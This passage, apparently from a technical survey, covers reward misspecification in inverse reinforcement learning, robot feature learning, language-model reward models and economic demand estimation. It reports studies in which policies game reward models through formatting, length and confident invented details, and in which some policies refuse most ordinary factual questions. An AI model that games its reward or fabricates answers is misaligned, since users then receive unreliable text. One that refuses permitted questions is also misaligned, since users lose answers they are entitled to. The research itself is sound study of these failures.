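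Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, depends on the discount rate instead. Suppose a traveller can go straight to an inn or stop at a viewpoint on the way. Setting Φ to 100 at the viewpoint and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, adds 90 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracts 100 from the second. The second leg comes one step later, so a traveller who also discounts at 0.9 values the two changes at 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. For a traveller who discounts at 0.95, the same changes come to 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5, which is enough to reverse a mild preference for the viewpoint.

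Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when these two changes and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a learner that uses Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy can find the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution if all its assumptions are correct, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. But a learner that assumes the wrong dynamics or discount rate treats some changes as harmless even though they alter what the person would choose.

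This is why, as the 2023 theorem shows, none of the standard behavioural models guarantees the right optimal policies when the dynamics or the discount rate is wrong. A wrong probability for a single action in a single state is enough to break the guarantee. The theorem also covers any other model in which the two changes leave behaviour unchanged. The only exception is that the discount rate makes no difference in worlds where actions have no effect. Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily and can seldom establish afterwards which rate a person used. A wrong β, by contrast, only rescales the inferred rewards.

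The theorem requires exactly the right optimal policies. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a small error in the dynamics or discount rate would give similar policies, and they left the question for later work.

### STARC distance

Answering this question requires a measure of how wrong an inferred reward function is. Subtracting the inferred rewards from the true ones does not work, because the size of the difference does not show whether decisions change. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a large difference but changes no decision. Rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 lead to opposite decisions, even though they are almost equal.

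STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance avoids both problems. For each reward function, the calculation takes all the versions that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can produce and selects the one with the lowest sum of squared rewards. Dividing that version by its length removes differences of scale. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two resulting reward functions. It depends on the dynamics and discount rate used to judge the rewards, since these determine which differences are harmless.

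In a world with one state and a repeated choice, the first step only subtracts the average reward. Suppose Alice's rewards for an apple, bread and cake are 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting the average gives 1, 0 and −1, and dividing by the length of that vector gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The table compares these tastes with several that a learner might infer.

| Inferred rewards (apple, bread, cake) | Compared with Alice's tastes | STARC distance |
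|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | same order | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | bread and cake swapped | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | no preference at all | 0.5 |
| 3, 0, 3 | at right angles to hers | 0.71 |
| 1, 2, 3 | opposite order | 1 |

Reward functions at a distance of 0.5 are unrelated, not opposite. Skalse and Abate describe them as nearly orthogonal. The distance between any real preference and complete indifference is also 0.5. If anything, "unrelated" overstates the difference, because by their formula two exactly orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart. Swapping Alice's second and third choices is enough to reach 0.5.

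STARC distance is useful because it limits how much true reward a robot can lose. If the distance is small, any policy change that looks like an improvement under the inferred reward can lower true reward only slightly, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some apparent improvement lowers true reward a lot. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC distance up to constant factors.

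### Errors in the dynamics and the discount rate

The 2024 theorems show that the earlier supposition was wrong, at least as a guarantee. If the dynamics contain any error, however small, a STARC distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. Skalse and Abate proved the same for errors in the discount rate.

To see where the figure of 0.5 comes from, suppose Alice wrongly believes the odds are even, while the learner knows the real odds. If she values calm at +50 and storm at −50, the expected value of a trip seems to her to be zero, so she behaves as if she didn't care. She would behave the same way with the opposite values. At the real odds, these two reward functions are 1 apart, so any reward function the learner infers from her behaviour must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

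When the learner has the wrong odds and the person has the right ones, the proof gives a stronger result, that no guarantee below 1 is possible. The bottom row of the harbour table is an example, since it reverses Alice's only decision. The theorem gives the weaker figure because it covers both situations.

Skalse and Abate also give an example with a grid whose edges wrap around, so that every square is alike. On firm ground, each step goes where the walker intends. On slippery ground, a step to the right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. One reward function might give +1 for any move with a rightward part. Another might give −1 for a straight move right and +2 for each diagonal move to the right, which also averages +1 on slippery ground. If each function gives the opposite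 rewards for moves to the left, the two are indistinguishable on slippery ground. On firm ground there are no diagonal moves, so the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left. A learner that watched someone only on slippery ground, even with a perfect model of how they slip, could not tell which way that person would want to go on firm ground.

### Behaviour that differs slightly from the model

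A separate theorem in the same paper covers learners that have the right dynamics but observe a person whose behaviour differs slightly from what the behavioural model predicts. In this case, the learner can infer rewards opposite to the true ones. A learner can tolerate such deviations only if very different reward functions always lead to noticeably different behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models don't meet this condition, because small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that no model with this property guarantees any distance below 1, however small the deviation.

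For example, suppose tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee to someone who chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. They pick tea 50.25 per cent of the time. If coffee were worth 0.01 more, they would pick tea 49.75 per cent of the time. A deviation of half a percentage point from the formula is therefore enough to make a learner infer the opposite preference. Even with no deviation, the learner would need to see about 160,000 choices before the share of tea was two standard errors above one half.

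This result is less alarming if the person really cares so little, since the wrong drink lowers their reward by only 0.01. STARC distance ignores the size of rewards, so it counts the reversal in full. Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't remove the problem, because adding a large potential-shaping term makes the rewards bigger without affecting any choice. In their longer paper, however, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the counterexample is close to complete indifference, and that assumptions about the person's true reward could exclude it.

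Near-random behaviour can also come from someone who has a strong preference but chooses erratically. If tea is worth 10 more than coffee and β is 0.001, the person again picks tea 50.25 per cent of the time. A slight habit that the model leaves out, such as reaching for the nearer tin, could then make a strong preference for tea look like a preference for coffee.

### How far the theorems reach

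All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that a badly wrong reward function fits the behaviour, but a real learner might not choose it. In the harbour, a learner with a prior that favours small rewards would choose +10 for both kinds of weather rather than −90 and +110. It would be wrong about storms, but it would still take Alice sailing.

Errors in the dynamics or discount rate cause this problem whatever the person's preferences are, not only when they are unusual. Skalse and Abate show that for every true reward function, there is another that is very different in the real world but that the learner cannot distinguish from it. Assumptions about the person are therefore not enough, and any solution must also limit the reward functions that the learner considers.

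They suggest one such limit, which is to let the reward depend only on the current state and the action. The theorem about dynamics relies on rewards that also depend on the next state, so under this limit S′-redistribution cannot change the reward, and the theorem may no longer apply. The corresponding restriction for the discount rate is less useful. If only one move can earn a reward, potential shaping is impossible, but the discount rate then has no effect on which policies are best.

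Removing the next state from the reward does not resolve the ambiguity in the harbour example. Suppose Alice receives her +50 or −50 one step later, for being on a calm or stormy sea. Her reward now depends only on the current state, but her decision to sail still reveals only an average of the two values. The general reason, which Skalse and Abate noted in 2023, is that even when the reward depends only on the state and action, potential shaping and S′-redistribution can together produce changes that neither could produce alone.

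More varied evidence helps. Suppose Alice sometimes sails from a sheltered bay where the sea is calm on 90 per cent of days, and the learner knows this. A trip from there is worth 40 to her, and the only values that now fit her behaviour in both places are +47.5 for calm and −27.5 for storm. Both signs are right, although the learner still has the harbour's odds wrong by 10 percentage points. If it were wrong by only 1 point, it would infer +49.7 and −47.1, so the error in the inferred values shrinks roughly in proportion to the error in the odds. Describing the reward by very few features has a similar effect. The ten-vase calculation had only one unknown weight, but its sign still changed because the error in the dynamics was large.

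Even when the answer is unique, a small error in a probability can matter if the stakes are high. The error in an action's value is the error in the probability times the difference in value between the outcomes. If every outcome is worth between −100 and 100, an error of 0.001 changes a trip's value by at most 0.2. But suppose the discomfort of a seat belt is worth −1 to Alice on each drive, and the belt makes an accident 5,000 less bad for her. If accidents happen on one drive in a thousand, wearing the belt is worth 5 − 1 = 4 on average, so she nearly always wears it. A learner that puts the chance of an accident at zero can explain this only by the feel of the belt, so it infers that she values that feel at +4 instead of −1, and its robot would fasten her belt even in a parked car.

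### Results in which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves the proportional limit on the error in the reward weights by assuming that exactly one reward function fits the data best. That assumption holds when Alice sails from both the harbour and the bay, but not when she sails only from the harbour.

Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best fit. They also find the proof's main condition opaque. It requires the probability of the data to fall steeply on every side of the best-fitting weights, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether this normally happens. A third objection is that the proof measures error by the ordinary distance between weights, which can be small even when a preference is reversed. If the true weight is +0.1 and the learner infers −0.1, the distance is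 only 0.2. A proportional limit on this distance therefore protects the signs of large weights better than those of small ones.

Experiments partly support the proportional view. Chan, Critch and Dragan, whose study Skalse and Abate cite, found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the models improve.

Zolnouri and Cayci derived a similar limit for learning from comparisons. Wrong dynamics have a narrower role there than in IRL, because the learner uses its dynamics model only to estimate hidden states, not to work out what a person expected from each action. If the learner could see every state, this source of error would disappear.

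Their analysis follows the error in two steps. The first is from the model to the learner's estimate of the hidden state. Let e_T be the distance between the learned and true parameters of the dynamics, and e_O the same distance for the model of what the learner observes. In the long run, the expected error in the estimated state is at most

B × (e_O + (3 − 2κ′) e_T / 2) / (1 − α), with α = (1 − κ)(4 − 3κ′).

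B limits the size of the model's features. κ is the overlap between next states and κ′ is the overlap between observations, and both also appear in the condition for old errors to fade, α < 1. With κ = 0.8, κ′ = 0.5 and B = 1, α is 0.5 and the limit is 2(e_O + e_T). If both parameter errors are 0.01, the learner on average assigns at most 4 per cent of its probability to the wrong states. In this step, the limit is proportional to the error in the model.

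The second step, from the estimated state to the inferred reward, is less favourable. The part of the limit that comes from the wrong dynamics grows with the square root of the error in the estimated state, so making the state estimate 100 times as accurate reduces this part only about tenfold. For trajectories of a fixed length, a better model also cannot reduce the limit to zero, because the guarantee on the state estimates includes an allowance for chance that does not depend on the model's error and rises slowly with the number of comparisons.

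The limit can also be too large to be useful, because much of it is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the largest total reward a course of events can have. If that total is 5, the factor is about 22,000. The limit also gives little weight to errors in features that hardly varied between the options people compared. If every pair of videos showed equally dusty rooms, a wrong sign on dust would barely count.

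Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the real dynamics exactly. A learner whose model includes settling dust but has the rate slightly wrong can meet this condition. If the model cannot represent settling dust, it has no true parameter setting, so e_T is undefined and the limit does not apply. Zolnouri and Cayci leave for future work an extension to broader classes of dynamics, with a separate term for whatever the model cannot represent.

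## A robot arm and reward models: missing and misleading features

A learner can have a perfect model of the dynamics and still lack a feature that the person cares about. It then has to explain the person's behaviour with the features it has, and may give one of them a weight with the wrong sign.

### The algebra of a missing feature

Suppose a shopper's true utility for a product is −1 × price + 2 × quality. In the shops she uses, quality rises by 0.8 on average for each extra unit of price. A learner sees the prices and her ratings but has no feature for quality. When the price goes up by 1, her rating falls by 1 because of the price and rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 because of the quality. The learner therefore infers a weight on price of

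−1 + 2 × 0.8 = +0.6,

and concludes that she likes paying more.

In general, if θ₁ is the true weight on a feature the learner has and θ₂ the true weight on one it lacks, the inferred weight is

θ̂₁ = θ₁ + θ₂δ, with δ = Cov(f₁, f₂) / Var(f₁).

The slope δ is the average change in the missing feature per unit increase in the known one. The sign reverses when θ₂δ has the opposite sign to θ₁ and is larger in size. For this shopper, this happens when δ exceeds 0.5. With a slope of 0.2, the learner would infer −0.6, which understates her dislike of high prices but has the right sign. Collecting more ratings does not correct the error. If the learner is given choices instead of ratings, the size of the estimate also depends on how much quality varies among products at the same price. The sign is still the same as with ratings if that variation is symmetric and does not depend on price.

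The formula also covers misleading features. If the person doesn't care about the known feature, θ₁ is zero and the feature gets a weight of θ₂δ only because it accompanies something they want. If θ₁ and θ₂δ have the same sign, the learner overvalues a feature the person likes. With several known features, one missing feature can distort all their weights.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the same regression algebra to measure how strongly a learned reward relies on each feature. They stress that the resulting weights depend on the data as well as the reward. If the shopper moved to a town where price and quality were unrelated, the inferred weight on price could change from +0.6 to −1 even though her tastes stayed the same.

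Like the odd weights on batteries and apples in the gridworlds, a wrong sign on price is harmless as long as price and quality change together. A robot that buys more expensive goods will usually bring home better ones. But if two shops sell the same bottle of oil for 10 and 12, the robot will choose the one for 12. It calculates a gain of 1.2, while the shopper loses 2.

### A push that the robot cannot explain

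In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied missing features with a robot arm that people correct by hand. In their example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table.

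The arm follows the path with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of features. After a push, the usual update is

θ′ = θ − α (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)),

where Φ adds up each feature along a path and α sets how fast the robot learns. If a push reduces the total distance from the table from 10 to 8 and α is 0.1, the cost weight on that distance rises by 0.2, and the arm plans a lower path. The robot makes this update whatever the reason for the push.

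Bobu and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it straight down. If they push mostly sideways, they probably want something else. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known feature by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

β̂ = k / (2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

k is the number of joints, which is 7 for this arm, and β̂ estimates the β of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose lowering the arm as far as it went needs a push of size 3. If the person's push has size 3.1, β̂ is about 5.7, and the push makes sense as a request to go lower. If it has size 5 and is mostly sideways, β̂ is about 0.2. The person then seems to be acting almost at random under every preference the robot can represent, and the robot takes this as a sign that it lacks the feature they care about.

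To decide what counts as a low β, the researchers asked 12 people to correct either the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup it was carrying. They then varied which of these features the robot knew about. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it. The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature it knows, and it shrinks its update when that probability is low.

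Twelve people then used the complete system on four tasks. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. Its model included the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the path people had been told to teach. When the model lacked the relevant feature, this error was significantly smaller with the new method than with the usual update (p = 0.001). When the model included it, the two methods did not differ detectably (p = 0.9991). The participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not report that the robot understood or completed the task better.

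This last result is expected, because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong preference. The arm would no longer stay close to the table, but the woman in the example would still have to push it away from her body every time.

### When a known feature hides the missing one

The method works less well when a known feature happens to fit the person's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, in which people guide the arm along a whole path. The robot had three features, including distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It assigned probabilities to combinations of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β.

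Twelve people showed the arm how to keep coffee away from the laptop, and 10 of their demonstrations led to the right weights with a high β. When they showed it how to keep coffee away from their own bodies, for which it had no feature, β was low for all sets of weights, as the researchers had hoped. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. If someone later moved the laptop to the far side of the table, a robot with this preference could bring the coffee closer to the person to keep it away from the laptop.

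The shopper's case is similar. If quality followed price exactly, a weight of +0.6 on price would predict every one of her ratings perfectly, and she would look entirely rational to the learner. The check can reveal a missing feature only to the extent that the feature varies independently of the known ones. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem that grows with the number of preferences a robot can represent, because one of them is more likely to fit the evidence. They recommend more varied evidence, such as demonstrations from several starting positions.

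β can also be low when the robot has the right feature. For the task of staying close to the table, the robot's feature added up the arm's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the arm gradually, which the robot's model treated as irrational. The method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people move.

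### High test accuracy, poor behaviour

A learner given more features may still use the wrong ones. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to infer rewards from comparisons in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot arm has to feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on the patient's arm.

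The researchers knew the true reward for each task. They took a policy that performed the task well and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 trajectories of varying quality. A program compared every pair by the true reward, producing 52,326 preferences. The networks learned to predict these preferences with the Boltzmann formula. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. The table gives averages over three runs.

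| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Task success, trained on learned reward | Task success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy that failed than to the one that succeeded, so the failures did not come from poor policy training. In Reacher, for example, an arm that spun very fast scored 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

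In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front. Suppose we measure the spoon's position in centimetres from the mouth, with negative values in front and positive values behind. At positions −10, 0 and +10, the part of the true reward that depends on distance is −10, 0 and −10, while a reward equal to the position is −10, 0 and +10. The two are equal everywhere in front of the face, so comparisons from there cannot distinguish them. Behind the head, the learned preference is reversed because the learned reward rises as the spoon moves farther from the mouth.

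The spinning arm has a different cause. Reacher's true reward does not depend on speed, but in the training data fast movement was slightly more common in good states. This gave speed a small positive weight, θ₂δ in the formula. The weight hardly affected comparisons within the range of speeds in the data, so accuracy stayed high. The trained policy then spun the arm far faster than anything in the data, until the speed term outweighed the rest of the learned reward. When Tien and colleagues removed the features that do not affect the true reward, performance in Reacher improved drastically. This did not help in the feeding task, because the true reward there depends on the spoon's position.

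Missing features did even more damage. With features for the food, such as how much had landed in the patient's mouth or on the floor, one version of the feeding robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. Without them, success fell to 4.0 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and the learned reward put extra weight on a joint angle and on parts of the arm's movement unrelated to the goal. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without information about the food, so the robot did not need this information to do the task. It was needed to learn a reward that captured the task.

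More data raised success in the feeding task from 5.7 per cent with 780 comparisons to 43.7 per cent with 7,140 and 60.3 per cent with 52,326, but success in itch scratching never rose above 1.3 per cent. Accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly. When the researchers added noise to the stated preferences, some networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent. With enough data, though, the learned reward was roughly right for a simulated cheetah whose true reward is essentially its forward speed.

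*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion, in which a learned reward relies on correlations that happen to hold in its training data. It compares the problem to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent learns to run right instead of fetching the coin.

### Overvalued, ignored and inverted features in language models

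The reward models behind chatbots give each answer a score, and developers train the language model to score highly. Nobody specifies a reward model's features by hand, but researchers can measure how the score changes with properties such as length, format or agreement with the user. Many of the known faults exaggerate something people like, and a smaller number reverse a preference.

Reward models' preference for formatting is mostly an exaggeration of a preference people have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined human choices in data widely used to train reward models. When only one of two answers used lists or similar structure, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on the data also favour structured answers, and a policy can exploit this.

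In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models against two small reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, which had the same training data and nearly the same accuracy. They compared the scores with those of two larger reward models, which stood in for true quality. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in the small models' scores was not matched in the larger models' scores. The researchers stripped the formatting from answers and scored them again. They estimated that formatting accounted for 35 per cent of this unearned reward when both the policy and the reward model came from Qwen, but at most 4 per cent with the Llama reward model. Length was associated with 14 to 30 per cent, and in one case the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Formatting also became more common in three published series of language models at the stage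 where their developers trained them on preferences.

Training can also overcorrect a reward model's preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models a choice between correct and incorrect answers to school maths questions. The correct answer was either concise, at about 171 words, or padded to about 477. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, did worse with the padded version and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models had a pronounced preference against longer maths answers. This reversed bias may not invert what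 people want, since few readers enjoy padding, but it is a mistake to let brevity outweigh correctness.

Some features that should have a large effect on the score have almost none. Wang and colleagues asked 300 factual questions and sometimes suggested a wrong answer. The larger reward models scored responses that adopted the wrong answer 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than those that did not, but the small ones scored both about the same. Training therefore neither increased nor reduced the tendency to follow the user's mistake. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) explains why such a tendency is hard to correct with a single score. The training method learns from differences in score between answers to the same question, so it cannot learn to prefer a correct answer to a flattering one if both score the same.

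Fein and colleagues found a stronger effect of agreement. They used only questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

Tests that change one feature at a time provide evidence of truly inverted preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. On average, people mildly disliked having more of a feature, while the reward models favoured it, with correlations of −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the models'. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is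 worse than chance. For structure, they disagreed in only about 15 per cent.

The formula for a missing feature suggests how jargon could get the wrong sign. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. If experts use more technical terms, jargon accompanies knowledge, and a reward model that measures knowledge poorly rewards jargon instead. That reward is a mistake when two answers differ only in jargon, because the knowledge in them is the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the training data.

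Reward models may also mishandle expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models favoured the confident one. The researchers assumed that a sensible reader would prefer the one that admits doubt, but they did not ask people.

Wang and colleagues also asked about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. The reward model built on Qwen gave higher scores to invented details than to admissions of uncertainty, and the policies trained on it invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83 to 95 per cent before this training. The policies trained on the Llama reward model invented details in only 17 and 30 per cent of cases, but they also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions, leaving 67 and 98 per cent unanswered, and typically explained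 how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model could check facts, so both scored answers by their style.

The accuracy of these measurements depends on the standard used to judge quality. The two larger reward models in Wang and colleagues' study are among the five that Fein and colleagues tested, so they too favour confident wrong answers. Judges from other model families agreed with them on 85 to 87 per cent of pairs, which supports the broad pattern, but the judges could share the same faults.

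### Corrections that overshoot or move the problem

The most direct remedy is to train on data in which the misleading feature no longer accompanies quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers without a given feature and had a language model add it to the rejected answer. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model that jargon, for example, does not make a poor answer good. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The models had already favoured structure and flattery no more than people did, so the extra training made them favour these features too little.

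*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries to avoid overshooting by training the reward model to ignore irrelevant differences between answers. Some of its training pairs differ mainly in one property that matters, such as accuracy. Others attach two answers to a question that neither addresses, so the differences between them are irrelevant and the reward model should score them as a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests whether a reward model ignores length by rewriting answers to different lengths with the same content, and reports that its own training method largely achieves this.

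Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activity over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction *p* that represents length. They then removed this direction from the activity *h* for each answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

In the older reward model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across all five models on a standard benchmark fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The same method failed for agreement with the user, because removing the agreement direction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

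Even a successful correction can shift the problem to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with a penalty for each token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The reward model gave higher scores to several superficial features, so when length was penalized, the policy could still increase its reward by sounding confident.

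They also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected. All three can look identical on old answers and differ only on answers written by the newly trained policy. The gap that Tien and colleagues found between test accuracy and behaviour therefore applies to corrections too. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed included the evidence needed to show that it had worked. They recommend training or selecting policies with the corrected reward, then checking whether other features have changed.

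### Learning the missing features from people

Engineers can add the feature that the learner lacks instead of correcting the weight on a misleading one. In an itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger networks, perfect preferences and removing irrelevant features, but the robot still did not learn to scratch. Its performance improved drastically when they added a single feature that recorded whether a proper scratch had taken place.

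A robot in a home cannot rely on a researcher to supply such a feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the user teaches it to the robot. If the robot lacks a feature for how close the coffee is to a laptop, the person guides the arm from right above the laptop, where the feature is strong, to far away, where it is weak. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) calls this movement a feature trace. Since the feature only decreases along the trace, any two points form a comparison, and a trace with 20 points gives 190 comparisons. The robot trains a small network on these comparisons, adds the network's output to the list of features, and then learns a weight for it.

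In experiments with a real arm and a user study in simulation, this approach needed less data than learning a reward directly from raw positions, and its rewards worked better in new situations. Each trace concerns one feature, whereas a demonstration mixes everything the person cares about. In the 2022 paper, the robot can ask for traces once it detects that a feature is missing, or the person can use them to teach every feature before giving any demonstrations.

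If the robot has to detect the gap itself, it has the same weakness as the β check. If the person cares about their clothes but the robot infers that they care about the laptop, it won't detect a gap or ask any questions. Traces can also contain misleading correlations. If the person always lifts the arm as they move it away from the laptop, the new feature may partly measure height.

Language models can suggest features with less effort from the user. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) considers a person who shows a robot how to throw away a can and moves differently when electronics are nearby. The instruction does not explain the difference. The program describes both scenes to GPT-4, states that the person's behaviour changed, and asks for preferences that could explain the change, with a probability for each. If one explanation stands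 out, such as "avoid electronics", the program adopts it; otherwise, it asks the person. GPT-4 then selects the relevant objects and properties in the scene, and the robot learns from a version of the scene that contains only those.

Peng and colleagues report that the method captured such unstated preferences in simulated tasks, in a user study and on a real mobile robot. The method relies on GPT-4 to predict what people usually want, so it prompts the person for unusual or personal preferences. In the simulations, it could choose only from a vocabulary of 48 objects and 17 colours and textures. The robot copies the person's actions and does not infer reward weights, so the study does not show whether better features would have corrected a wrong sign.

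More recently, Wang and colleagues used a language model to find features that a reward model overvalues. They collected 228 pairs of answers of nearly equal quality that the reward model scored very differently, and had the language model describe how each pair differed. Grouping the descriptions gave 25 candidate features, including bulleted key points, closing summaries and lists of outside resources. This search starts from the reward model's errors, so it can reveal features that nobody had thought of. But it requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which a household robot does not have.

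### Are good features facts or values?

Without a list of features to restrict the learner, too many rewards fit its observations. Alice's ten vases can be dusty or clean in 1,024 combinations. With a single weight on dust, the learner can give the exact combination it observed a probability of at most about 0.002. If it can assign a separate reward to every combination, it can give a large reward to the observed one and none to the rest, which raises that probability to nearly 1. A robot with this reward would keep the same three vases dusty and the other seven clean, and would have learned nothing about dust. Shah notes that ordinary IRL has the same problem, since a reward for doing exactly what the person did explains any recording.

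A list of features rules out such degenerate rewards, but the list has to contain the right features. Shah was unsure whether good features are more like facts about the world or more like values. There seem to be natural ways of dividing up the world, and a powerful AI system would probably find them. But he added that these divisions may seem natural only because people already think in those terms.

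Experiments since then give some support to both views. Deep RLSP learned its features from random movements, without human labels, and they were good enough to recover physical skills such as balancing on one leg. Position and speed help predict what happens next, so representing them helps any system model the world well. The scratching feature, by contrast, requires the tool to touch the itch, to have moved far enough since the last contact, and to press no harder than a set limit. Nothing in the physics of the arm singles out this combination, which matters only because it relieves the patient.

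GPT-4's suggestions do not settle the question, because it had already been exposed to human concepts through the human writing it learned from. They do show that a system can pick up many of these concepts without anyone listing them. A learner can also study which features people care about. But a robot can learn what counts as a good scratch only from the person with the itch, whereas it could discover that dust settles by watching an empty room.

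## Buyers and listeners: wrong signs in real data

Economists infer what people want from what they buy, and some of their estimates imply that people prefer to pay more. Their data is useful for studying inverted inference outside simulations because the correct sign is hardly in doubt. People should prefer lower prices, since a household that pays less for the same television service has money left for something else.

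Demand estimation, as economists call this work, resembles IRL with a single step. Each product has features, including its price, and buyers choose by the logit model, which is the Boltzmann formula under another name. If the only data are total sales, the learner fits

ln(sⱼ / s₀) = θ · f(j),

where sⱼ is the share of potential buyers who choose product *j* and s₀ is the share who buy nothing. If 2 per cent choose a product and 80 per cent buy nothing, the left side is ln(2/80) ≈ −3.7.

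The data never include everything buyers can see, such as style or reliability, and better products tend to cost more. The weight on price can therefore come out too high, as it did for the shopper whose ratings gave a weight of +0.6.

### Scanners and cars

*The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations* (Trajtenberg, 1989) estimates how much buyers gained from improvements in CT scanners, using a version of the logit model that groups similar scanners together. In some of the estimates, buyers appeared to prefer higher prices, most likely because the more expensive machines were better in ways missing from the data. A positive weight on price also makes it impossible to express the gains in money, because the calculation divides by the value of a dollar saved, which would be negative.

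With cars, the same problem changed the size of the weight on price but not its sign. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, studied essentially every car model sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990, a total of 2,217 combinations of model and year. They fitted the simple logit model, then corrected it for unrecorded quality.

| Feature | Weight without correction | Weight with correction |
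|---|---|---|
| Price, per $1,000 | −0.089 | −0.216 |
| Horsepower relative to weight | −0.121 | +1.965 |
| Air conditioning as standard | −0.035 | +1.289 |
| Miles per dollar of fuel | +0.263 | +0.052 |
| Size | +2.341 | +2.355 |

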